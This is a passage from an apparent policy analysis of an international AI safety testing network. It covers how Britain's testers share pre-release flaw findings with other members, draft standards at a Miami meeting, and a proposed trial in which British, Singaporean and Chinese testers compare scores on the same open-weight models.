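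When British testers next find a serious flaw before a release, it will also be useful to see when the Network's other members learn of it. If they hear in time to prepare, the inner circle will have served them well, but if they read about it in the press, the critics will have a strong example. The next joint exercise could show whether Canada and Kenya run models themselves, and whether any developer lets the Network test one before release.

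The Miami meeting should give an early sign of whether British expertise can lead to a wider agreement. The draft standards will mean more if governments outside the Network, particularly China's, propose changes and Britain accepts some of them.

A trial could test neutral verification before anyone relies on it. British, Singaporean and Chinese testers could run the same public test on one American and one Chinese open-weight model, then compare their scores. In 2024, scores from three institutes in friendly countries differed by more than nine points on a reading test. If British and Chinese inspectors' scores differed that much after a treaty took effect, the gap could look like cheating.
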